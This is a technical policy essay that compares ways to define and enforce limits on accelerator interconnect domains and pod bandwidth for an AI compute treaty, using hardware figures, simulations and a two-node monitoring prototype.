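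The cards will reach any fixed speed much sooner. Growing at 41% a year from 200 GB/s, they would pass the H100's NVLink speed of 450 GB/s in a little over two years. These rates come from a few products by one company, so the dates are rough, but the contrast would hold even if the rates were far off. A rule based on the ratio between the two networks could last for decades, while one based on a fixed speed will probably last for one or two hardware generations.

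AMD is narrowing the gap faster than NVIDIA and has a commercial reason to do so. In AMD's simulation of 8,000 MI455X GPUs training a large mixture-of-experts model, adding a third network card per GPU cut training time by up to 13%.

### Delay

Delay separates the two networks less clearly than bandwidth. Aimuyo, Gandhi and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Purlin*, measured the NVLink round trips in the table. Bandwidth tripled between the A100 and the B200, but the delay did not improve. Li's simulated RDMA read over Ethernet took 2.2 µs, about as long as the NVLink round trips. The two results are not directly comparable, because the simulation involved a processor instead of a GPU and had no competing traffic. Still, they are close enough that a limit on the delay of one trip would be a poor boundary between the networks.

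Predictability is a better distinction. According to *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026), every pair of GPUs in a scale-up domain has the same delay and bandwidth, while on a scale-out network both vary with the route and with other traffic. CloudMatrix 384 nearly meets this standard across 48 servers. Zuo and colleagues report that communicating between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. By that measure, its 384 accelerators form one domain, though they don't under the copper rule or the tier rule.

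### Bandwidth that falls in steps

In other large machines, bandwidth drops at more than one point. NVIDIA's DGX GH200 had two tiers of NVLink switches. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) reports that each GPU had 450 GB/s to the first tier but only half as much bandwidth between the tiers. A GPU could therefore send 450 GB/s within its group of eight, but only 225 GB/s beyond it if every GPU was sending to other groups. If the definition of a domain required a minimum of 300 GB/s per GPU, the domain would end at eight GPUs, while a minimum of 200 GB/s would include all 256.

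The UB-Mesh design, which Liao and other Huawei engineers describe in a 2025 paper, has more levels. Each accelerator has 72 UnifiedBus lanes. Eight accelerators on a board connect directly to one another, eight boards form a rack, and 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 accelerators. Switches then join pods into a SuperPod of about 8,000. By default, 16 of each accelerator's lanes carry traffic between racks.

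The table shows the estimated number of lanes per accelerator that leave each group, assuming the 56 lanes that stay in the rack are spread evenly over an accelerator's 14 direct neighbours, seven on its own board and seven on the other boards.

| Group | Accelerators | Lanes per accelerator leaving the group | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 72 | – |
| Board | 8 | 44 | 1.6 times |
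| Rack | 64 | 16 | 2.8 times |
| Pod | 1,024 | 4 | 4 times |

Bandwidth falls by a factor of 18 from the first row to the last, but no single step is larger than the drop at the edge of an H800 server. If a domain ended at the first drop of five times or more, there would be no edge anywhere in a pod. With a threshold of two times, the domain would be the rack of 64.

Huawei designed the steps to match the traffic. In its analysis of training a two-trillion-parameter model, tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism (which splits long texts across chips) produced about 97% of the traffic. Tensor parallelism usually stays within 8 to 64 neighbouring accelerators. Data parallelism, which has to reach much further, produced just over 1%.

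The bandwidth between racks could change a lot with little effect on training. Huawei simulated a SuperPod with different numbers of inter-rack lanes. Going from 8 lanes to 16 improved performance by 0.44% for texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and going from 16 to 32 improved it by 1.85% for texts of 64,000 tokens or more. Huawei used its own simulator but checked it against prototype hardware. If the results are even roughly right, a vendor could halve the bandwidth at the edge of a rack to create the drop a treaty required, and its customers would lose little performance.

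Google's torus raises another difficulty, because its speed depends on which chips are communicating. An Ironwood chip can send 600 GB/s in total, split across six neighbours at 100 GB/s each. Suppose 4,096 of these chips form a 16 by 16 by 16 torus, and every chip in one half sends data to the other half. Only 512 links cross the middle in each direction, so each of the 2,048 senders gets 25 GB/s, a quarter of what a GB300's network card carries. The torus is very fast for a ring all-reduce, in which chips send only to their neighbours, but slow when all chips send to distant chips at once. A speed threshold would have to specify which traffic pattern it applied to.

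### Choosing a number

A threshold of 350 GB/s of total one-way bandwidth would work fairly well for accelerators now on sale or announced. It is above the 300 GB/s of Helios's network cards and below the roughly 390 GB/s inside CloudMatrix 384. It would correctly classify every row of the first table except the A100 and H800, whose NVLink bandwidth is below the threshold.

The threshold would soon be outdated, because one more increase in AMD's scale-out bandwidth could exceed it. It would also encourage vendors to build products that stay just below it, at 349 GB/s, as Nvidia designed the H800 to stay under the 600 GB/s export limit.

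A bandwidth limit set relative to computing speed would stay useful longer than a fixed one. Prasanna divides the bandwidth of each network by the GPU's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. In one direction, the H100 can send 0.46 bytes per thousand operations over NVLink and 0.05 over InfiniBand. For the B200, the figures are 0.40 and 0.02. A limit of 0.1 would correctly separate NVLink from InfiniBand on both GPUs, and it would also count the H800's NVLink, at 0.20, as scale-up.

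Prasanna estimates that computing speed grows by 48% a year and network capacity by 25 to 32%, so bandwidth per operation falls by 11 to 16% a year. At that rate, NVLink's bandwidth per operation would take eight to twelve years to fall from the B200's level to the limit. The rule works poorly for slow processors with fast links. NVIDIA's H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an ordinary 400 Gbit/s network card gives it 0.34 bytes per thousand operations, so a whole data centre of H20s on InfiniBand would count as one scale-up domain.

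### A definition that depends on the job

All of these numbers are somewhat arbitrary, because they don't say what the speed is for. Xu and colleagues start from the job instead. Under their definition, a fabric is scale-up for a particular job, divided among accelerators in a particular way, if it meets three requirements:

- it connects enough accelerators to hold one complete copy of the model;
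- each accelerator gets enough bandwidth in the phase that needs the most;
- collective operations finish quickly enough in the phase most sensitive to delay.

The fabric has to meet these requirements in practice, with other traffic present, so its advertised speed is not enough. Xu and colleagues describe the effective size of a domain as the number of accelerators over which the fabric can keep meeting them.

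The first requirement alone varies by a factor of 64 across published examples. The decode figure comes from Zuo and colleagues, and the others come from Xu and colleagues.

| Job | Accelerators in one group |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, answering users | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading prompts (prefill) | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, training | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3, generating text (decode) | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V3, training | 1,024 |

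Xu and colleagues warn that the last figure describes how DeepSeek divided the model, not a single physical domain. None of these groups fitted inside one NVLink domain, since both companies used eight-GPU servers. Taken literally, the definition would mean that NVLink in an H100 server is not a scale-up fabric for Llama inference, because it connects only eight GPUs and the job needs 16, but Meta ran this job on pairs of such servers. The size requirement describes what an engineer would like, so a treaty should probably use only the other two requirements.

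### How long one all-reduce takes

For bandwidth and delay, Xu and colleagues use a standard model of communication time:

time ≈ rounds × latency + data ÷ bandwidth

A round is a step that cannot start until the previous one has finished. Latency is the fixed delay of each round, including the time to start and synchronise the transfer. Data is the total amount one accelerator has to send, and bandwidth is the transfer rate it achieves in practice.

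The main example is tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B across eight accelerators. The model represents each token as 16,384 two-byte numbers, so a batch of 8,192 tokens makes an array of 268.4 MB. Each accelerator has its own partial version of that array, and the accelerators have to add the eight versions together.

In a ring all-reduce, the accelerators cut the array into eight pieces of 33.6 MB. For seven rounds, each passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Every accelerator then has one finished piece, and they pass the finished pieces around in seven more rounds. Each accelerator sends 14 pieces, or about 470 MB. It needs 235 GB/s to finish in 2 ms, or 470 GB/s to finish in 1 ms.

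The table applies the same formula to other speeds, ignoring latency, which would add only 0.14 ms over fourteen rounds of 10 µs each. The last column is for a DeepSeek-V3 example with 117 MB per accelerator.

| One-way bandwidth | Where an accelerator has it | Llama all-reduce | DeepSeek exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s | NVLink in a GB300 NVL72 | 0.5 ms | 0.13 ms |
| 400 GB/s | Roughly, UnifiedBus in CloudMatrix 384 | 1.2 ms | 0.29 ms |
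| 300 GB/s | NVLink on an A100; network cards in Helios | 1.6 ms | 0.39 ms |
| 200 GB/s | NVLink on an H800; network cards for Rubin | 2.3 ms | 0.59 ms |
| 100 GB/s | Network card in a GB300 NVL72 | 4.7 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 50 GB/s | Network card for an H100 | 9.4 ms | 2.3 ms |

With a 2 ms budget, the line falls between 200 and 300 GB/s. NVLink on an H800 is too slow, but the network cards in a Helios rack are fast enough. At nominal speed, the scale-out network of a 2026 machine therefore crosses this line. Whether it does in practice depends on congestion. NVIDIA claims that Spectrum-X reaches 95% of nominal speed, at which the all-reduce would take about 1.65 ms. It gives 60% for standard Ethernet, at which the all-reduce would take 2.6 ms.

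Software can move an H800 across the same threshold. *FlexLink* (2025) describes a program that sends some of the data over PCI Express and network cards while NVLink is busy, which raises bandwidth by up to 27%. That increase would cut the H800's time from 2.3 ms to about 1.85 ms.

Xu and colleagues offer the 2 ms budget as an illustration, but computing time gives a rough justification for it. At 40% of peak speed, eight H100s need about 17 ms to run 8,192 tokens through one layer of the model, or about 8 ms of computing per all-reduce. If the GPUs have to wait for the data, a 2 ms all-reduce adds a quarter to the running time, and a 4.7 ms one adds more than half.

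A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so the same all-reduce would have to finish in 0.9 ms to add only a quarter to the computing time. That requires about 535 GB/s, well beyond what Helios's network cards can deliver. Scale-out networks are now crossing the threshold set by a budget fixed in milliseconds. If a treaty instead set the budget as a share of computing time, faster chips would need faster links to qualify, and scale-out networks would stay below the threshold for longer.

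### Generating one token

When a model generates text, the transfers are tiny and latency matters much more. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with two all-reduces in each, so it runs 252 for every token. Xu and colleagues assume that a token should take 10 to 25 ms and that communication should use at most a tenth of that. This leaves 1 to 2.5 ms for communication per token, or 4 to 10 µs for each all-reduce.

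A 100 GB/s card could send the 33 KB for one token in one layer in a third of a microsecond, so the number of rounds matters more than the bandwidth. If one round over NVLink takes 1.4 µs, half the round trip that Aimuyo and colleagues measured on the B200, the 14 rounds of a ring take about 20 µs and exceed the budget. Each GPU could instead send all its data directly to the other seven in one round. It would send seven times its data instead of 1.75 times, but the exchange would take less than 2 µs before software overhead.

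The same GPUs and cables would therefore fail the test with one algorithm and pass with another. Communication software is still improving quickly. Aimuyo and colleagues replaced the usual software in an inference system with eight A100s and made communication up to 1.79 times as fast without changing the hardware.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the effect of software

In the DeepSeek-V3 example of expert parallelism, an accelerator sends each of its 512 tokens to eight experts on other accelerators. Each token is represented by 7,168 two-byte numbers, so the accelerator sends 58.7 MB and receives about as much back in results. Xu and colleagues allow 0.5 to 1 ms for the total of 117 MB, which requires a bandwidth of 117 to 235 GB/s.

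Over the network cards of DeepSeek's H800s, the exchange would take 2.3 ms, so InfiniBand is too slow and the domain ends at the eight GPUs of a server. But DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, which halves the InfiniBand traffic and cuts the time to about 1.2 ms. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts at one byte per number instead of two, which cuts the time further, to about 0.9 ms.

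That is within the looser budget, so by this calculation DeepSeek's software turned 64 GPUs on eight servers into a scale-up domain for this job without any hardware changes. The calculation ignores latency and assumes full network speed, so the real network may have missed the budget. Even so, under the workload rule, a developer who adapts a model to slow links enlarges the domain, so a less skilled developer would have a smaller one on identical hardware.

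### A standard test job

A treaty could avoid most of this variation by specifying one standard test job. Inspectors would run it on larger and larger groups of accelerators until it exceeded a time limit, and the last group to finish within the limit would count as the domain. They would not need to see the operator's models or data.

The Llama all-reduce would give far too large a domain, even though it seems a natural choice. In Microsoft's cluster of 64 NVL72 racks, each rack can first add up its own data over NVLink, leaving every GPU with the total for one seventy-second of the array, or 3.7 MB. GPUs in matching positions then combine these pieces across racks, each sending about 7.3 MB, which takes 0.07 ms at 100 GB/s. Finally, each rack shares the result internally. The NVLink steps take about 0.6 ms, so unless network delays added more than a millisecond, the whole all-reduce would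 finish in well under 2 ms and all 4,608 GPUs would count as one domain.

An all-to-all exchange avoids this problem because every message is different, so the racks cannot combine messages before sending them. With the DeepSeek figures, the exchange would take 1.2 ms over the racks' network cards and 0.13 ms over NVLink. A 1 ms budget would therefore correctly put the domain's edge at 72 GPUs, but the margin is narrow, and Rubin's network cards would meet the budget.

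The all-to-all test would also split Google's pods into smaller groups. In a torus of 4,096 Ironwood chips, half of each chip's data would have to cross the middle at 25 GB/s, which takes 2.3 ms. That is too slow to pass, even though Google built the torus to train a single model across all those chips. A treaty could count any group that passes either test, but the all-reduce test would then include whole data centres again.

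### The four tests

A speed limit fits today's systems better than the earlier definitions do. A limit of 350 GB/s gives a single domain of 72 accelerators for an NVL72 or a Helios rack, 144 for the largest Trainium3 system and 384 for CloudMatrix, and it excludes InfiniBand. It works least well for tori and stepped fabrics such as UB-Mesh, where the boundary depends on how the drafters define bandwidth across a group. The workload rule has a better rationale, but it can give one machine several boundaries on the same day, depending on the workload.

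Inspectors can check speed by counting an accelerator's links and multiplying by the rated speed of each, or by running a benchmark. The link count is more reliable, since an operator could slow the links in software before a benchmark. The workload rule in its original form is much harder to check, because inspectors would have to know which model the operator was running and how the operator had divided it. A standard test job removes that problem, but an operator could slow it down as easily as any other benchmark.

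A developer could evade a speed limit by buying GPUs with slower links, and the time model gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose a vendor sold a B200 with 349 GB/s instead of 900. Each Llama all-reduce would take 1.35 ms instead of 0.5, and the forward pass would take about 20% longer if the GPUs had to wait for the data. Expert parallelism and careful scheduling would reduce the slowdown. A developer facing a cap of 72 accelerators might accept it, because none of the slower GPUs would count as part of a domain. An operator could evade the workload rule by declaring a job that communicates very little and running a different one after the inspectors had left.

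A fixed speed threshold would need revision every hardware generation or two. Tying it to computing speed might make it last about a decade, but would misclassify chips like the H20. The workload rule would not need rewording for new hardware, but it only becomes enforceable once the treaty names a model, a batch size and a time budget. For Llama 3.1 405B and a time budget of 2 ms, the limit is 235 GB/s, which AMD's network cards already exceed.

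## Imposing a boundary with bandwidth limits

The definitions so far rely on an edge that engineers have already built into a machine, but a treaty could create one. It would assign every accelerator to a pod and cap the bandwidth from each pod to anything else, whether the cable carries NVLink, Ethernet or UnifiedBus. Inspectors would need a list of the chips in each pod, the numerical limit, and good reason to believe that traffic on every cable leaving the pod stays within it.

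The idea of limiting bandwidth between pods began with the fixed set. It depends on training needing far more traffic between pods than inference does, which is true as long as each pod can run a permitted model on its own.

### Gradients compared with text

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 TB, and a pod that holds one copy of the model must send and receive about that much every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages 134 GB/s each way, or about 270 GB/s in total. They round this to 10¹¹ bytes per second.

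The inference estimate assumes a pod of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second. A token of text is about two bytes after compression, so the pod exchanges about 1.4 MB/s with the outside, or roughly 10⁶ bytes per second. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

The estimate is rough, but only large errors in the inputs would change the conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports 6,182 tokens per second per GPU for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which would mean slightly less text traffic. If a training step took 100 seconds instead of ten, the ratio would still be over 10,000.

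By comparison, the gap between scale-up and scale-out links is small, ranging from a factor of 4 for the H800 to 48 for Google's Ironwood. A rule that only forced pods to communicate at scale-out speed would not slow this training run at all, because the network cards in a GB300 rack can send 7,200 GB/s, more than 50 times what the run needs. To block training, a limit has to be far below the speed of both networks, so it hardly matters which network a cable belongs to.

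### Four GPUs on two machines

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small test of the idea that used two Microsoft Azure nodes, each with two A100 GPUs and no NVLink. GPUs in the same node communicated over PCI Express at about 32 GB/s, and a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s) joined the nodes. The links inside the nodes were less than three times as fast as the link between them, and that difference would make a poor boundary under a speed rule.

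A program on each node read the hardware's traffic counters and reported them every 15 seconds to a database, which could raise an alert when traffic exceeded a threshold. Most of the published figures are five-minute averages.

The training tests fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model across both nodes. Each model's parameters were divided among all four GPUs, so the nodes had to exchange parameters as well as gradients, which takes about 50% more traffic than ordinary data parallelism. The inference tests generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

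The post gives some speeds in bits and others in bytes, so the table shows both.

| Traffic between the nodes | In bytes | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the link | 12.5 GB/s | 100 Gbit/s |
| Training, average | 2–3 GB/s | 16–24 Gbit/s |
| Proposed hard limit | 1 MB/s | 8 Mbit/s |
| Image generation, peak | about 700 kB/s | 5.6 Mbit/s |
| Text generation, average | about 10 kB/s | 80 kbit/s |

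In one comparison, training averaged only about 1 GB/s, which is still 100,000 times the text traffic. Video needed less bandwidth than images because the GPUs spent longer computing between transfers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default threshold of 1 to 10 Mbit/s, which is 125 kB/s to 1.25 MB/s. The lower end would have interfered with image generation, even at one picture every two seconds. They conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, since data that takes an hour to send at 2 GB/s would take 12 weeks. Their monitor also detected a training method designed to communicate much less than usual.

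The text model ran on a single node, so the 10 kB/s figure excludes the much heavier traffic of a model split between nodes. Each node was in effect a pod that could run the whole model, so the experiment supports a bandwidth limit around such pods but did not test inference across several of them.

### How low the limit should be

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested tentative limits based on theoretical calculations of what would let tokens through but not gradients. They expected that loading a large model could take months. Loading the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B over two months would correspond to about 160 kB/s.

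Later proposals for bandwidth limits on rack-sized pods differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mainly because they assume different amounts of inference per rack. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its limit on average use. It estimates that Google had chips equal to three million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That works out at about 6,200 tokens per second for a rack equal to 100 H100s, or around 20 kB/s of text. The essay proposes a limit of 100 kB/s in each direction.

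An average over all of Google's chips is a poor estimate for a busy rack, because some of those chips were idle or doing other work. The GPUs in SemiAnalysis's test processed about 70 times as many tokens per rack as that average. At two bytes per token, their traffic would be almost 900 kB/s, nine times the essay's limit.

Lucid Computing instead calculates that a GB200 NVL72 rack could read at most 450,000 prompt tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB/s of plain text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Prompts full of images could need 30 to 60 MB/s. To leave a margin, Lucid Computing recommends a limit of 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

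The table applies these limits to the 671-billion-parameter model, assuming one byte per parameter for loading it and two for its gradients.

| Limit for one pod, each way | Basis | Time to load the model | Time to send the gradients once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kB/s | Average text use | 78 days | 155 days |
| 1 MB/s | Two-node prototype | 8 days | 16 days |
| 125 MB/s | Peak use, including images | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
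| 7,200 GB/s | No limit (GB300 network cards) | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Lucid Computing's limit seems the most practical of the three. Each exchange of gradients would take three hours, which would still make training impractical when a step normally takes ten seconds. The stricter limits would hinder training even more, but would also obstruct permitted work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB/s, so the limit that worked for their two nodes would be too low for a full rack.

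The looser limit protects less, however. Lucid Computing estimates that, under its design, training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPUs or 350 times as long. Claude wrote the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody has built the system yet. The estimate also assumes an additional safeguard, a router that sends users' requests to pods at random so that an operator cannot easily pass data from one chosen pod to another.

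Loading a model exceeds any of these limits unless the operator is willing to load it slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose allowing rare bursts, or loading models from a server that the inspectors trust, after checking that the file is a permitted model. An exception only for traffic into the pod would be safer than one for both directions, because pods training together must send results out as well as receive them.

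### Where to put the limiter

Monitoring software on each node is the quickest option to deploy. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company could deploy their monitor in a couple of person-weeks, but it runs on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". A security chip could verify the software, but the inspector would still need to know that the software covers every link. The prototype counted traffic only on the main Ethernet card and PCI Express, not on management networks.

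A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, can be separated from the operator's software. AMD describes a mode for its Salina DPU in which the card sits in the path of the traffic and takes only power from the server, which needs no driver for it. Whoever manages the card over the network could still change the bandwidth limit, so inspectors would have to control its firmware and passwords.

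According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design prototyped a limiter of this kind in 2026, using DPUs to restrict the bandwidth of each compute tray. Amodo Design has also tested the harder task of recording what crosses a link. In its *Network Traffic Hashing*, an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU computed digital fingerprints of data at no more than about 162 Gbit/s, too slow for a 400 Gbit/s link. A separate server with a 32-core processor kept up with that link for packets of 1,500 bytes or more. If a limiter reduced the traffic to 1 Gbit/s, even the DPU could easily fingerprint all of it, so a bandwidth limit could make more detailed checks easier to add later.

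A limiter could also sit where the pod connects to the rest of the data centre. Lucid Computing's design puts one traffic shaper at this point, where inspectors can guard it more easily than dozens of cards inside trays. If neither side trusts the other's equipment, each could supply a shaper, with the two connected in series so that the stricter limit always applies. The shaper must be close enough to the pod to limit traffic between pods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world, but a bandwidth limit there would not restrict gradient exchange among hundreds of pods in the same building.

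The simplest limiter is a slow cable. An operator could disconnect the InfiniBand cables between racks and leave one gigabit Ethernet port per rack, which cannot carry more than 125 MB/s whatever the software does. The inspector would then only need to trust that nobody had added another connection. To prevent added connections, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections. Its design allows for hidden leaks of a few kilobits per second, less than a thousandth of even the 1 MB/s limit. The paper describes these defences as achievable in a guarded facility, but it is based on a three-week research project.

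I would expect a treaty to use more than one of these.

### When one fabric carries everything

A GB300 NVL72 is easy to isolate if the pod is a single rack. The operator leaves NVLink as it is and removes or limits the rack's 90 network cards (72 for traffic between accelerators and 18 for storage and management). In an NVL576, the operator would also have to disconnect the optical NVLink cables between racks.

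A Helios rack has more kinds of outgoing link to check. AMD describes a front-end network for users and storage, a scale-up network and a scale-out network. All of them can use Ethernet, and Broadcom promotes it for every scale. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) shows Ethernet inside racks, between racks and between data centres under the heading "Ethernet Everywhere". A rule based on protocol fails on such systems, but an imposed bandwidth limit can be applied without distinguishing these networks, because it requires every cable that leaves the pod to be slow.

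On a converged fabric such as UnifiedBus, the operator can't isolate a pod just by removing its network cards, because the fast links also lead to other pods. In Huawei's UB-Mesh design, each accelerator has 16 lanes that leave its rack of 64 accelerators. A treaty that defined a rack as a pod would have to deal with the 1,024 scale-up lanes leaving each rack.

Slowing those lanes to the limit would work badly because the processor might have to wait for data. In Li's simulation, a 64-byte load over UnifiedBus took about 500 nanoseconds. At 1 MB/s, transferring the data alone would take 64 microseconds. The inspection hardware also barely exists. Ordinary traffic shapers and DPUs handle Ethernet, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about tapping the optical links between accelerators, including whether the split signal would need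 amplification.

It would be better to disconnect the fast links between pods and provide a separate slow path. Huawei's converting switches turn UnifiedBus packets into Ethernet packets at the edge of a domain, so each pod could keep one of these switches as its exit, with a standard traffic shaper on the Ethernet side. Google could leave the optical links on the faces of a 64-chip cube unconnected and send text through the host machines' network, provided that no fibre led to an optical circuit switch that could rejoin the cubes.

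This solves the inspector's problem at the operator's expense. Huawei designed the Atlas 950 so that 8,192 accelerators could work together, and dividing it into pods of 64 would turn it into 128 separate machines. Operators would have paid for links they could not use and would probably ask for larger pods.

### Inference that does not fit in one pod

Large inference systems often divide a single request among several groups of accelerators, which gives operators another reason to want larger pods. The factor of 100,000 does not account for this, because it is based on only text crossing the edge.

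Many inference systems use one group of processors to process prompts and another to generate answers. The first group has to send the second its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the prompt doesn't have to be processed again. Prasanna reports a measured cache size of 70.3 kB per token for DeepSeek-V3. A token of text takes about two bytes, so its cache entry is about 35,000 times as large.

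The cache for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens is 0.29 GB. Sending it takes almost five minutes at 1 MB/s and 2.3 seconds at 125 MB/s. Prasanna calculates that delivering it within 40 milliseconds would require 58 Gbit/s, or 7.2 GB/s.

In an extreme case, the gap between training and inference narrows to less than a factor of three. Suppose a 72-GPU pod only read prompts, at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, and sent every cache entry to another pod. It would send about 51 GB/s, while training needs 134 GB/s each way.

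AI agents can add even more traffic, because their context grows as they work. Prasanna models a 20-step agent session in which 30% of the steps move to another site, along with the cache. Each session transfers about 25 GB, so starting ten sessions per second would produce around 2 Tbit/s (250 GB/s), nearly the total in the training estimate. Prasanna works for a network operator that sells long-distance capacity, and its planned tests have not yet checked these calculations.

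The operator can avoid most of this traffic by keeping both stages in one pod, or by sending the text again and recomputing the cache. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a compact cache, Prasanna finds that recomputing the cache is faster than transferring it when a request gets less than 9 to 14 Gbit/s, which is far above all the proposed limits. The limit would therefore make inference more expensive but not prevent it. Lucid Computing's random router adds to that cost, because a follow-up question usually reaches a pod that has no cache of the conversation. Lucid's design also requires web searches and other tools to run outside the pod.

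Experts are harder to divide between pods. In the DeepSeek-V3 example from Xu and colleagues, an accelerator sends about 115 kB for each token to reach its eight experts in one layer, and receives about the same amount back. If those experts were all in another pod, sending one token's data at 1 MB/s would take over a tenth of a second, and the model would repeat this in dozens of layers.

Even ordinary scale-out speeds limit inference throughput. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a 72-GPU rack with eight-GPU servers. When the model's experts occupy more than eight GPUs, the servers communicate with each other at 50 GB/s, while GPUs in the rack communicate at 900 GB/s. The rack processed up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as the servers when each user received 125 tokens per second. Operators confined to eight-GPU pods would lose even the 50 GB/s connection.

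A pod therefore has to hold every expert of a permitted model, and preferably both stages of inference. DeepSeek generated text from V3 on groups of 144 GPUs, so a limit of 128 chips per pod would force some operators to change their systems. Raising the bandwidth limit to let operators split inference across pods would be a mistake, because cache transfers need almost as much bandwidth as training. Allowing larger pods is safer, up to a certain size.

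### Training that stays under the limit

A bandwidth limit at the edge of a pod does not affect training inside it. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 72 B200s would take about 18 years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, so limiting pods to one rack would seriously hinder a frontier run. But the same rack would reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training, in about six months. A treaty with that threshold would need some other check on training inside each pod. If the treaty allowed a whole Atlas 950 as one pod, the bandwidth limit would barely restrict training.

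Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they used only four GPUs and small models, whereas production systems use dozens of GPUs per copy of a model and combine several kinds of parallelism. They did not study the experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time, or scientific work such as weather simulation. They also warn that better methods of distributed training could eventually work within the bandwidth limit.

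Reinforcement learning is the most important case left untested. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference and can take up most of the computing, so the traffic between pods may look much more like permitted use than pre-training traffic does. Fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the parameters also sends much smaller gradients. The factor of 100,000 applies to training all of a model's parameters from scratch, and developers now rely on much more than such training to improve their models.

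For this reason, a bandwidth limit alone may not be enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that measuring only the split between training and inference would not suffice against a government or company developing AI covertly. Checking a sample of the pod's answers against the declared model would reveal more, but inspectors would then need access to the content of the traffic, which a simple limiter does not need.
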